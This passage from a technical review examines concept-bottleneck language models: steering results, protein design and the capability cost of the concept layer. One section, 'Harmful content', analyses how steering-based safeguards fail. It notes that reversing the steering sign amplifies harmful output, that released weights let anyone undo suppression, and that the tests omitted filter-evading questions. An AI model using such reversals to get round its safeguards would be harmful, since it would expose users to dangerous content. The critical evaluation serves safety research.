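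The same experiment gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the Guide Labs scores. With 500 concepts, the margin of error on the difference between the two methods was about ±0.025. If Steerling-8B's scores vary about as much from concept to concept, the margin with 72 concepts would be about ±0.07. Prompting's 0.136 lead on the pretrained model is clearly larger than that, and the 0.10 gain from the steering phases is somewhat larger. The 0.008 gap between 1.148 and 1.156 is too small to indicate a real difference.

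Prompting also did best in AxBench's original results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, say AxBench found prompting much more effective than sparse autoencoders or LoRA. They add that the comparison may be unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. AxBench's prompts are also more forceful than the one in the Guide Labs test. GPT-4o-mini writes a separate prompt for each concept, telling the model that it must always include the concept in its answers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that such prompts average 93 tokens and score 1.079 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

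Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether wrong labels explained the poor performance of sparse autoencoders in AxBench. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts with words such as "baseball", to find autoencoder features that were active in posts with a particular tag. They then steered with the best matches, choosing a separate strength for each feature. The autoencoders came close to LoRA but still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had first discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, so the result applies to good features rather than typical ones. Guide Labs, by contrast, drew its 72 concepts at random.

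The arithmetic of this kind of steering is very similar to an edit in Steerling-8B's concept layer. The program first computes what the autoencoder fails to reproduce of the hidden state x, changes the value of one feature from z to α, and then adds the missing part back. Everything else cancels, leaving

x + (α − z) d

where d is the feature's direction. In Steerling-8B, changing a concept's value by Δ gives h + Δ K_i. Both edits add a multiple of a fixed direction to the hidden state, but K_i belongs to the language model itself and d to the autoencoder.

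Other methods don't need an autoencoder. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) change the activations of a limited number of neurons spread over many layers. For each concept, they compare the model's activations on 72 texts that contain it with those on 72 texts that don't, and then search for the neurons and strengths that work best together. With about a thousand neurons, their method did about as well on AxBench as recent methods that alter the whole hidden state. Each new concept requires a new search. Steerling-8B already has a direction for each of its named concepts, but a user who wants a different concept has to use its unnamed ones or a post-hoc method.

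None of these studies includes a concept-bottleneck model, so they can't show whether built-in directions steer better than estimated ones. Madsen and colleagues write that steering without prompts is "not possible in other existing models", but they cite earlier work that does this when they describe the method. They then argue, more modestly, that a direction the model already uses should work better than an estimate. They don't report a direct test, which would compare K_i with a direction estimated for the same concept from Steerling-8B's own activations, using the same prompts, strengths and judge.

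AxBench may not be the best basis for such a test. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's concepts, which are autoencoder features, are often very narrow and not organized by subject, and that its instructions are a general sample not specifically related to the concepts. A model with a vocabulary like Atlas might do better or worse on concepts people would actually ask for.

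### Concept units inside a sparse autoencoder

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) puts named concept units alongside autoencoder features, though in a system that works with images. The researchers started from an autoencoder with 65,536 features, which they had trained on the activations of an image-recognition network. Weng also worked on CB-LLM.

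Researchers gave each feature one score for how well a name fits the images that activate it, and another for how well the feature steers the model. For the second score, they set the feature to a high value in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked it to describe a blank white image in one word. The closer the answer was in meaning to the feature's name, the higher the score. Only 19% of the features were above average on both measures. Another 20% had a clear meaning but steered poorly, and 25% steered well but had no clear meaning. Many concepts a user might want had no feature.

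Kulkarni and colleagues therefore removed more than half of the features, keeping the 30,000 with the best combined scores, and trained new concept units for ideas that the remaining features didn't cover. One training loss rewards a unit for being detectable again after the system rebuilds the activations, much as Steerling-8B's respond loss rewards a unit for reacting to its own injected direction.

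| Units | Match with name | Steering, other units at zero | Steering, other units as for a white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Features they kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Complete new system | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The complete system steers better than the original autoencoder, but the table shows that the gain comes from removing poor features. The new concept units fit their names best but steer less well than the original features the researchers kept. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose those features partly for their steering scores, while the concept units had to cover whatever was left. Still, the concept units fit their names better and steer better than the average original feature.

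As in CB-LLM without adversarial training, a unit can be good at detecting its concept but less good at producing it. The scores are weak evidence about Steerling-8B, because giving a one-word answer to a blank picture is much simpler than writing 128 tokens of readable text. Kulkarni and colleagues name AlignSAE as a similar method for language models. It keeps the existing features and uses an orthogonality loss to separate them from the new named ones.

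### Protein properties

Control is easier to measure in proteins because a formula can replace the judge. Ismail and colleagues tested CB-pLM on the 14 properties that a program can calculate from the sequence. For each property, they tried to raise the value in 10,000 proteins where it was low and lower it in 10,000 where it was high. They blanked out 5% of each protein, up to a maximum of 25 amino acids, changed the concept value and had the model fill in the blanks.

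For comparison, they trained two other models of similar size on the same sequences and annotations. Both are conditional models that take the properties as tags, and one also learns to predict the properties. With respect to training, this comparison is fairer than any of those for text, where the competing models or methods were trained differently.

CB-pLM moved the property in the requested direction in nearly all cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Its accuracy was more than 15% above that of the other two models, and its average change was three times as large. When the researchers fed the results back in for further rounds, CB-pLM kept shifting the property each time, while the tagged models did not.

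However, the effect of an edit depends on which amino acids are blanked out. To raise aromaticity, it makes sense to blank out the ones that keep it low. CB-pLM finds them with a gradient, which estimates how much the predicted property would change if a blank replaced each amino acid. Choosing blanks this way roughly doubled the effect of an edit compared with choosing them at random. The simpler of the two tagged models can't predict properties, so the researchers gave it random blanks, which explains some of CB-pLM's advantage over it. CB-pLM also beat the other tagged model, which is the like-for-like baseline because it used the same kind of gradient.

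The researchers also tried to change two properties of each protein, its electric charge and its GRAVY, a measure of how strongly its amino acids repel water. They edited one concept after the other and counted a success only if both properties moved in the intended direction. CB-pLM succeeded 94% of the time, 34% ahead of the next best model. The success rate expected by chance was about 25%.

A user can partly predict from the output weights how well changing a concept will control the output. Ismail and colleagues deliberately spoiled one small model by changing the scaling of aromaticity during training. The weights from aromaticity to the amino acids all came out close to zero, and changing the aromaticity value did not control the proteins the model produced.

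In a more practical test, they redesigned siltuximab to lower its GRAVY value, making no more than five changes to its sequence. Siltuximab is an approved antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch that may make it less soluble. CB-pLM came second to LaMBO-2, which the researchers had trained specifically for this property. CB-pLM's proteins also remained about as natural as before, as measured with a separate language model. Second place is a respectable result for a general model, since the competing methods don't have to learn 718 concepts.

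All of this evidence comes from calculations rather than from proteins made in a laboratory. There is also little evidence about the other 704 concepts, such as biological functions, which are harder to control by applying the same shift at every blank.

### Harmful content

The developers of both text models propose using steering to prevent harmful answers. Sun and colleagues trained their four-unit chatbot on two conversation datasets, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat. The two units that classify the question were correct on 99.96% of test questions. When the researchers set the two answer units, the chatbot produced the requested kind of answer 91.37% of the time.

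The first figure is very high, but the test questions came from the same sources as the training data. If most of the harmful questions come from one collection and most of the benign ones from the other, a unit could do very well by recognizing the style of the collection. The test also doesn't include questions disguised to get past a filter. The second figure means that about one answer in twelve did not follow the setting, which would be a good result for a writing tool but is a high failure rate for a safeguard. The detection units don't set the answer units, so a developer who wants automatic protection has to add a rule that connects them.

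Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes two ways to stop Steerling-8B from giving harmful answers. The first identifies the concepts that are active while the model writes a harmful answer and suppresses them. The second records the pattern of concept values for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes this pattern when the model responds to a harmful prompt. In one example, the unsteered model answers a question about making an explosive device from household materials, and the steered model refuses.

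The company tested this on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard dataset. The share of prompts that led to a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%, a large drop for a base model without any safety training.

Guide Labs gives the same figure for both methods, although they do different things. Imposing the pattern of a refusal makes sense only if the program has already identified the prompt as harmful, and in that case it could print a refusal without using the model. Suppressing concepts is more interesting because the model still writes its own answer. But a model that can't express anything about explosives will also have trouble explaining how quarries work, and Guide Labs doesn't report in the post how suppression affects answers to harmless questions.

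The post also claims that steering was more effective than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of corrected behaviour. The fine-tuned model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the comparison changes both the model and the method. A fair comparison would fine-tune Steerling-8B on those examples and test the steered and fine-tuned versions on the same harmful and harmless prompts.

Anyone who can set the concept values can also steer the model towards harmful text. CB-LLM's chatbot has a unit for toxic answers, and raising it is as easy as raising the one for benign answers. In Steerling-8B, changing the sign of the steering strength turns suppression into amplification. A company can keep these controls to itself if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has released the weights, as Guide Labs has.

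Suppression also doesn't remove knowledge from the model. Sun and colleagues and Nguyen both call switching off a concept "unlearning", but the edit doesn't change the weights that store what the model has learned, so undoing it immediately brings back the old answers. Suppression can therefore reduce harmful answers to people who use the model through someone else's service, but it doesn't protect against people who run the model themselves.

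## What the concept layer costs in fluency and capability

Steering lowers the quality of generated text, but a concept layer may make a model worse even when nobody changes a concept value. Training has to minimize several extra losses, and the layer uses parameters and computation that could have gone into the transformer. The best way to measure this effect is to train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one with a concept layer and one without. CB-LLM's developers came fairly close to this, and Guide Labs ran a series of such comparisons on smaller models related to Steerling-8B, though not on Steerling-8B itself.

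### How fluent CB-LLM's text is

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each token. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

Researchers usually calculate perplexity on human-written text to evaluate the model that predicts it. Sun and colleagues instead used the original, pretrained Llama 3 to score text that CB-LLM generated without a prompt. A low value means that Llama 3 assigns high probability to CB-LLM's text. For comparison, they also scored text from a Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on the same datasets without a concept layer.

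| Dataset | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without adversarial training | Fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 116.22 | 59.19 | 84.70 |
| Yelp Polarity | 13.03 | 12.39 | 6.62 |
| AG News | 18.25 | 17.93 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia | 37.59 | 35.13 | 41.50 |

Sun and colleagues call CB-LLM's perplexity similar to that of the ordinary model. They argue that small differences don't matter because the perplexity of a sentence that isn't fluent can quickly rise to around 500. CB-LLM's values are all far below 500, which is good evidence that it doesn't write gibberish, but not that it writes as well as the ordinary model. Perplexity is best compared by ratios, and on Yelp CB-LLM's was nearly double the ordinary model's 6.62. On a ratio scale, that increase is about a sixth of the way from 6.62 to 500. Llama 3 gave a typical token in the ordinary model's reviews a probability of about 15%, compared with about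 8% for CB-LLM's. The paper also concludes that CB-LLM performs within 1% of ordinary models, but this is true only of its accuracy in detecting concepts.

The Yelp result also holds for the other two base models. CB-LLM's perplexity on Yelp was 47% higher than the fine-tuned version's with Llama 2 and 67% higher with Mistral. Across all three base models and four datasets, CB-LLM had the higher perplexity in ten of twelve comparisons, with both exceptions on DBpedia, and the geometric mean increase was about 38%.

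However, lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text. A model that keeps repeating stock phrases gets a very low score, because each repetition is easy to predict. The fine-tuned Llama 3 may therefore have written duller restaurant reviews rather than better ones. Conversely, SST2's sentences are in lower case with spaces before the punctuation, so a model that imitates them faithfully writes text that is hard for the pretrained Llama 3 to predict. This may be why even the ordinary model scored 84.70 there. Reader ratings would help, but Sun and colleagues collected them only for their classifier.

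Adding adversarial training raised perplexity by only 2% to 7% on Yelp, AG News and DBpedia, so it explains little of the gap between CB-LLM and the ordinary model on Yelp and AG News. Part of the gap may come from the new output layer that the conversion gives Llama 3, which has to learn from at most 100,000 texts, rather than from the concepts. Testing a model with a new output layer but no concept units would show how much. On SST2, adversarial training nearly doubled the perplexity, and without it CB-LLM did better than the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues report a single value for each model with no margin of error, so it is hard to know how much of this difference is due to chance.

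They also don't say whether they fixed any concept values while the model generated these texts. If they didn't, the figures leave out any damage from setting a unit to 100. If they did, the figures compare a model under intervention with one left alone, and the layer itself may do less harm than they suggest.

### Predicting amino acids

For CB-pLM, Ismail and colleagues calculated perplexity in the usual way, by having the models predict hidden amino acids in 10,000 real antibodies. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 33 tokens would score 33.

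| Model | 24 million parameters | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-pLM | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER (no concepts) | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 (no concepts) | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Model with property tags | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Model with tags that also predicts properties | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |

CB-pLM had lower perplexity than ESM2, a widely used protein model, at all three sizes they share. Compared with LBSTER, its perplexity was much lower at 24 million parameters and slightly higher at 150 million. A concept layer is unlikely to halve a model's perplexity, so other differences in training probably explain much of the gap at 24 million.

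The two tagged models are the baselines from the control tests and were trained on the same data as CB-pLM. At 150 million parameters, CB-pLM's perplexity was 22% higher than one baseline's and 17% higher than the other's. But the tagged models had an advantage in this test because the researchers gave them properties calculated from each antibody's sequence, which CB-pLM didn't receive. A model given a protein's aromaticity can compare it with the visible aromatic amino acids to estimate how many are hidden.

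Ismail and colleagues conclude that the concept layer causes no significant drop in performance. Their figures are consistent with that, but estimating the layer's effect would require an ordinary model trained on the same data, and the comparison doesn't include one. The table also doesn't show why CB-pLM stopped improving between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The layer could be responsible, or the test could be, since antibodies resemble one another and there may be little left to learn about them.

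### Training without the residual

Neither CB-LLM nor CB-pLM is a strict bottleneck, and in Steerling-8B the residual restores the full hidden state before the output layer. The most direct evidence of how much fluency and capability a strict bottleneck would lose comes from an experiment that Madsen and colleagues ran before the main training. They trained two versions of the billion-parameter setup from their teacher-forcing test, one with the residual and one in which the output layer received only the sum of the named and unknown concepts.

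The version without the residual was clearly worse. Its validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out text, was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test where the model picks the right continuation of a passage from four options, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual nearly halved the model's lead over chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, models of this size still score close to chance, so the team tracked the probability of the correct answer, which was also lower without the residual in the second half of training.

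At this model size, a strict bottleneck substantially reduces fluency and capability, even with about 135,000 concepts. The team didn't know whether the loss would grow in a larger model.

This is perhaps surprising, since these models had far more concepts than the 2,304 entries in their hidden state. But the unknown concepts share a compressed table that lets their sum vary in at most 256 directions. Madsen and colleagues tested the compression separately and found that it did not reduce capability, but in that test the residual could carry whatever the compressed concepts missed. They report no run with a full table and no residual, so some of the loss they attribute to removing the residual may come from the compression.

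Teacher forcing may also have worsened the strict version's results. Whenever the program supplied the target for the unknown part, the output layer received all or nearly all of the hidden state, even in the version without a residual. This happened at every step early in training and half the time by the end. The output layer was therefore trained less on the model's own concept predictions, which are all it would have in use.

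Steerling-8B lost only a little on standard benchmarks when Guide Labs removed its residual after training. The two results are compatible if the residual matters most during training. Steerling-8B trained on 45 times as much text as the small models, with random parts of the residual removed, so its concepts had more opportunity to replace the residual. If this explanation is right, a developer who wants a strict bottleneck might do better to train with a residual and remove it gradually than to omit it from the start. Benchmarks with a few fixed answers can also miss some degradation, so comparing validation loss would measure more precisely what the model loses without its residual.

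### How much of the model the layer takes up

With the residual in place, the concept layer's remaining drawbacks are its size and its effect on training. In Madsen and colleagues' smallest model, the transformer had 9.2 million parameters and the concept layer added another 73.6 million, or 89% of the total. The layer's share falls to 38% for a transformer of 200 million parameters, 12% for one of 1.5 billion and about 4% for Steerling-8B.

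The concept layer's share falls as models get larger because the rest of the transformer grows faster. If the hidden state doubles in length, each concept needs twice as many numbers, so the concept layer roughly doubles in size at most. The transformer's weights connect every entry of one vector to every entry of another, so their number quadruples, and larger models usually have more layers too. The team expects the share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

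That forecast assumes that the number of concepts stays the same, but Madsen and colleagues also hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept in Steerling-8B needs 4,096 weights for detection and another 4,096 for its vector. A million named concepts would therefore need 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the whole model has now. Unknown concepts need only about 512 numbers each because their table is compressed.

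The layer also adds computation. By the team's own formula, it accounts for about 1.8 billion of the roughly 56 billion arithmetic operations that Steerling-8B needs per training token, or 3%. This excludes labelling the training data. The annotator uses an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, and running it once over 1.5 trillion tokens would take very roughly another 2% of the training computation.

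### Matched runs with and without the layer

These shares don't include any harm that the concept losses do to the transformer. To measure the overall effect, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of small models on the same web text. Two families generate text from left to right, and two use masked diffusion. Only one family in each pair has a concept layer. The models with the layer also have the residual, so these runs add no evidence about strict bottlenecks.

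For each family, the team chose four compute budgets. At each budget it trained four to six sizes of model and adjusted the number of tokens so that the total computation stayed about the same. A model that is too small can't learn enough from the text, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so the best size lies in between. The team fitted a curve to the results to estimate that size and the loss it would reach. Finally, it fitted a power law to the four lowest losses:

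L(C) = a · C^α

Here C is the compute budget, L(C) is the lowest loss at that budget, and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. If α is −0.06, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.06, or about 0.87.

In the post announcing the technical report, Madsen and colleagues write that models with the concept layer follow ordinary models with "the same slope and a small constant gap". They conclude that the penalty for interpretability stays fixed as models grow. This is the most important claim about the penalty in the literature, because a growing one would rule out concept layers in the largest systems. The main results are below, with 90% intervals in brackets.

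| | Left-to-right, ordinary | Left-to-right, with concepts | Diffusion, ordinary | Diffusion, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for loss | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) |
| Estimated loss with unlimited compute | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) | 1.193 (0.613 to 1.356) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) | 1.942 (1.002 to 2.101) |

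In both pairs, the loss falls faster with the concept layer, and the intervals for the slopes don't overlap. For the diffusion models, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11.5% without the layer and by 15.3% with it. Unlike the post, the technical report says that the layer shifts the *exponents* by a small, fixed amount. But two curves with different exponents don't stay a constant distance apart.

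This difference favours Guide Labs, since it means the gap narrowed over the range the team tested. The team's explanation is convincing. The smallest models with a concept layer consist mostly of that layer, so they do unusually badly, and larger ones catch up as its share shrinks. If so, the slopes mainly reflect the shrinking overhead. Any harm from the concept losses themselves would become visible only once the overhead is negligible, and most of these models are too small for that.

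The largest compute budget in these runs was also only about 50 times the smallest, though the post describes the range as three orders of magnitude. In units of 10^18 operations, the budgets were 6, 10, 30 and 100 for the ordinary models and 10, 30, 110 and 309 for the concept models. Only two budgets are the same for both kinds of model, and a third pair is close, so the direct comparisons span little more than a factor of ten. The team chose higher budgets for the concept models because the concept layer would have dwarfed the smallest transformers. Steerling-8B used about 76,000 units, roughly 250 times the largest budget with the layer and 760 times the largest without it.

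Another reason for doubt is the exponent that determines how much larger the best model becomes as the budget grows. With ten times the budget, the best left-to-right model becomes 3.4 times as large without the concept layer and 4.2 times as large with it. For diffusion models, the figure falls from 4.3 times without the layer to 3.2 times with it. There is no obvious reason why the same layer should make the best model size grow faster in one case and slower in the other. The intervals for the two diffusion families overlap, so their true exponents may not differ. An appendix also gives two values for the exponent for diffusion with concepts, 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in the table beside it. If 0.686 were correct, adding the layer would raise the exponent in both pairs.

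The last row, which estimates the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, can't be taken literally either. In both pairs it is about 0.7 lower with the concept layer, which would mean that adding the layer makes text fundamentally more predictable. More likely, the curves bend differently at small sizes, and four budgets are too few to show where they level off.

Madsen and colleagues used the fits to predict Steerling-8B's validation loss. A curve that levels off predicted 2.61, and the finished model reached 2.72. This is a respectable forecast for such a long extrapolation, although the 0.11 difference in loss means that perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. A simple power law did much worse, predicting 2.25. The forecast is useful for planning another model of the same kind, but it doesn't measure how much the layer reduces performance, because the team neither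 made a matching forecast for an 8-billion-parameter model without the layer nor trained such a model.

The runs support the claim that the penalty didn't grow within the range of direct comparison, but they don't establish that it stays constant up to 8 billion parameters, let alone beyond.

### Steerling-8B beside other models

When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026, it said the model performed within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The later technical report compares it with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Besides HellaSwag and MMLU, the benchmarks are WinoGrande and PIQA (common sense), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and MATH (competition mathematics). All the models compared are base models.

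| Model | Training compute | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 7B | about 5 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
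| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

Madsen and colleagues point out that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models' average, although all of them used more computation. They add that it outscores the models with comparable compute budgets. It does outscore Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, which had about the same budget as those two, scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B.

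The table shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much the layer reduced its performance, because the models differ in too many other ways, including their training data. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B would trail Llama 2 and DeepSeek by one or two points instead of leading them. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after mid-training, which included extra mathematics. In a trial, training on just 10 billion tokens of a mixture that was half mathematics had raised the score by the same 30 points. If the score had stayed at 14.0, Steerling-8B's overall average would have been about 47, the lowest in the table.

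The diffusion training also affects scores, as the decline under heavy blanking late in pretraining suggests. In another trial, the team continued training on the same data with two blanking schedules, and the model scored 41.6% on MMLU with the even schedule and 28.0% with the heavy one. The schedule is unrelated to concepts, yet it changed the score by nearly 14 points, more than the average gap between Steerling-8B and most of its peers.

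LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B because it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The two score almost the same on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on PIQA and ARC-Challenge, but LLaDA leads by about 20 points on MMLU and by more on both mathematics tests. This pattern looks more like the result of different training data than a general weakness caused by the concept layer. But because LLaDA used twice the computation as well as different data, the concept layer could still be part of the cause.

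It is also debatable whether any capability lost by using diffusion should be attributed to interpretability. The scaling runs show that the concept layer also works in left-to-right models. But the Guide Labs team chose diffusion partly because the blanks provide a natural way to measure how much each word of the prompt matters, and because it suits steering whole phrases. If diffusion made the model weaker, some of that loss came from designing it for explanations and control.

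A smaller source of uncertainty is that most of the other models' scores come from their developers' own reports, which may have used different prompts or numbers of worked examples. The table also leaves out programming, where Steerling-8B is weak. Even after mid-training, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval and 11.0% in MBPP, two tests of writing short programs.

Isolating the concept layer's effect would require a second diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same schedules but without the layer. This would be expensive, since pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours. A cheaper option would be to extend the matched runs to transformers of 3 to 5 billion parameters at much larger training budgets. The layer makes up only 5% to 7% of such models, so any remaining gap would mostly reflect the concept losses' effect on the transformer.
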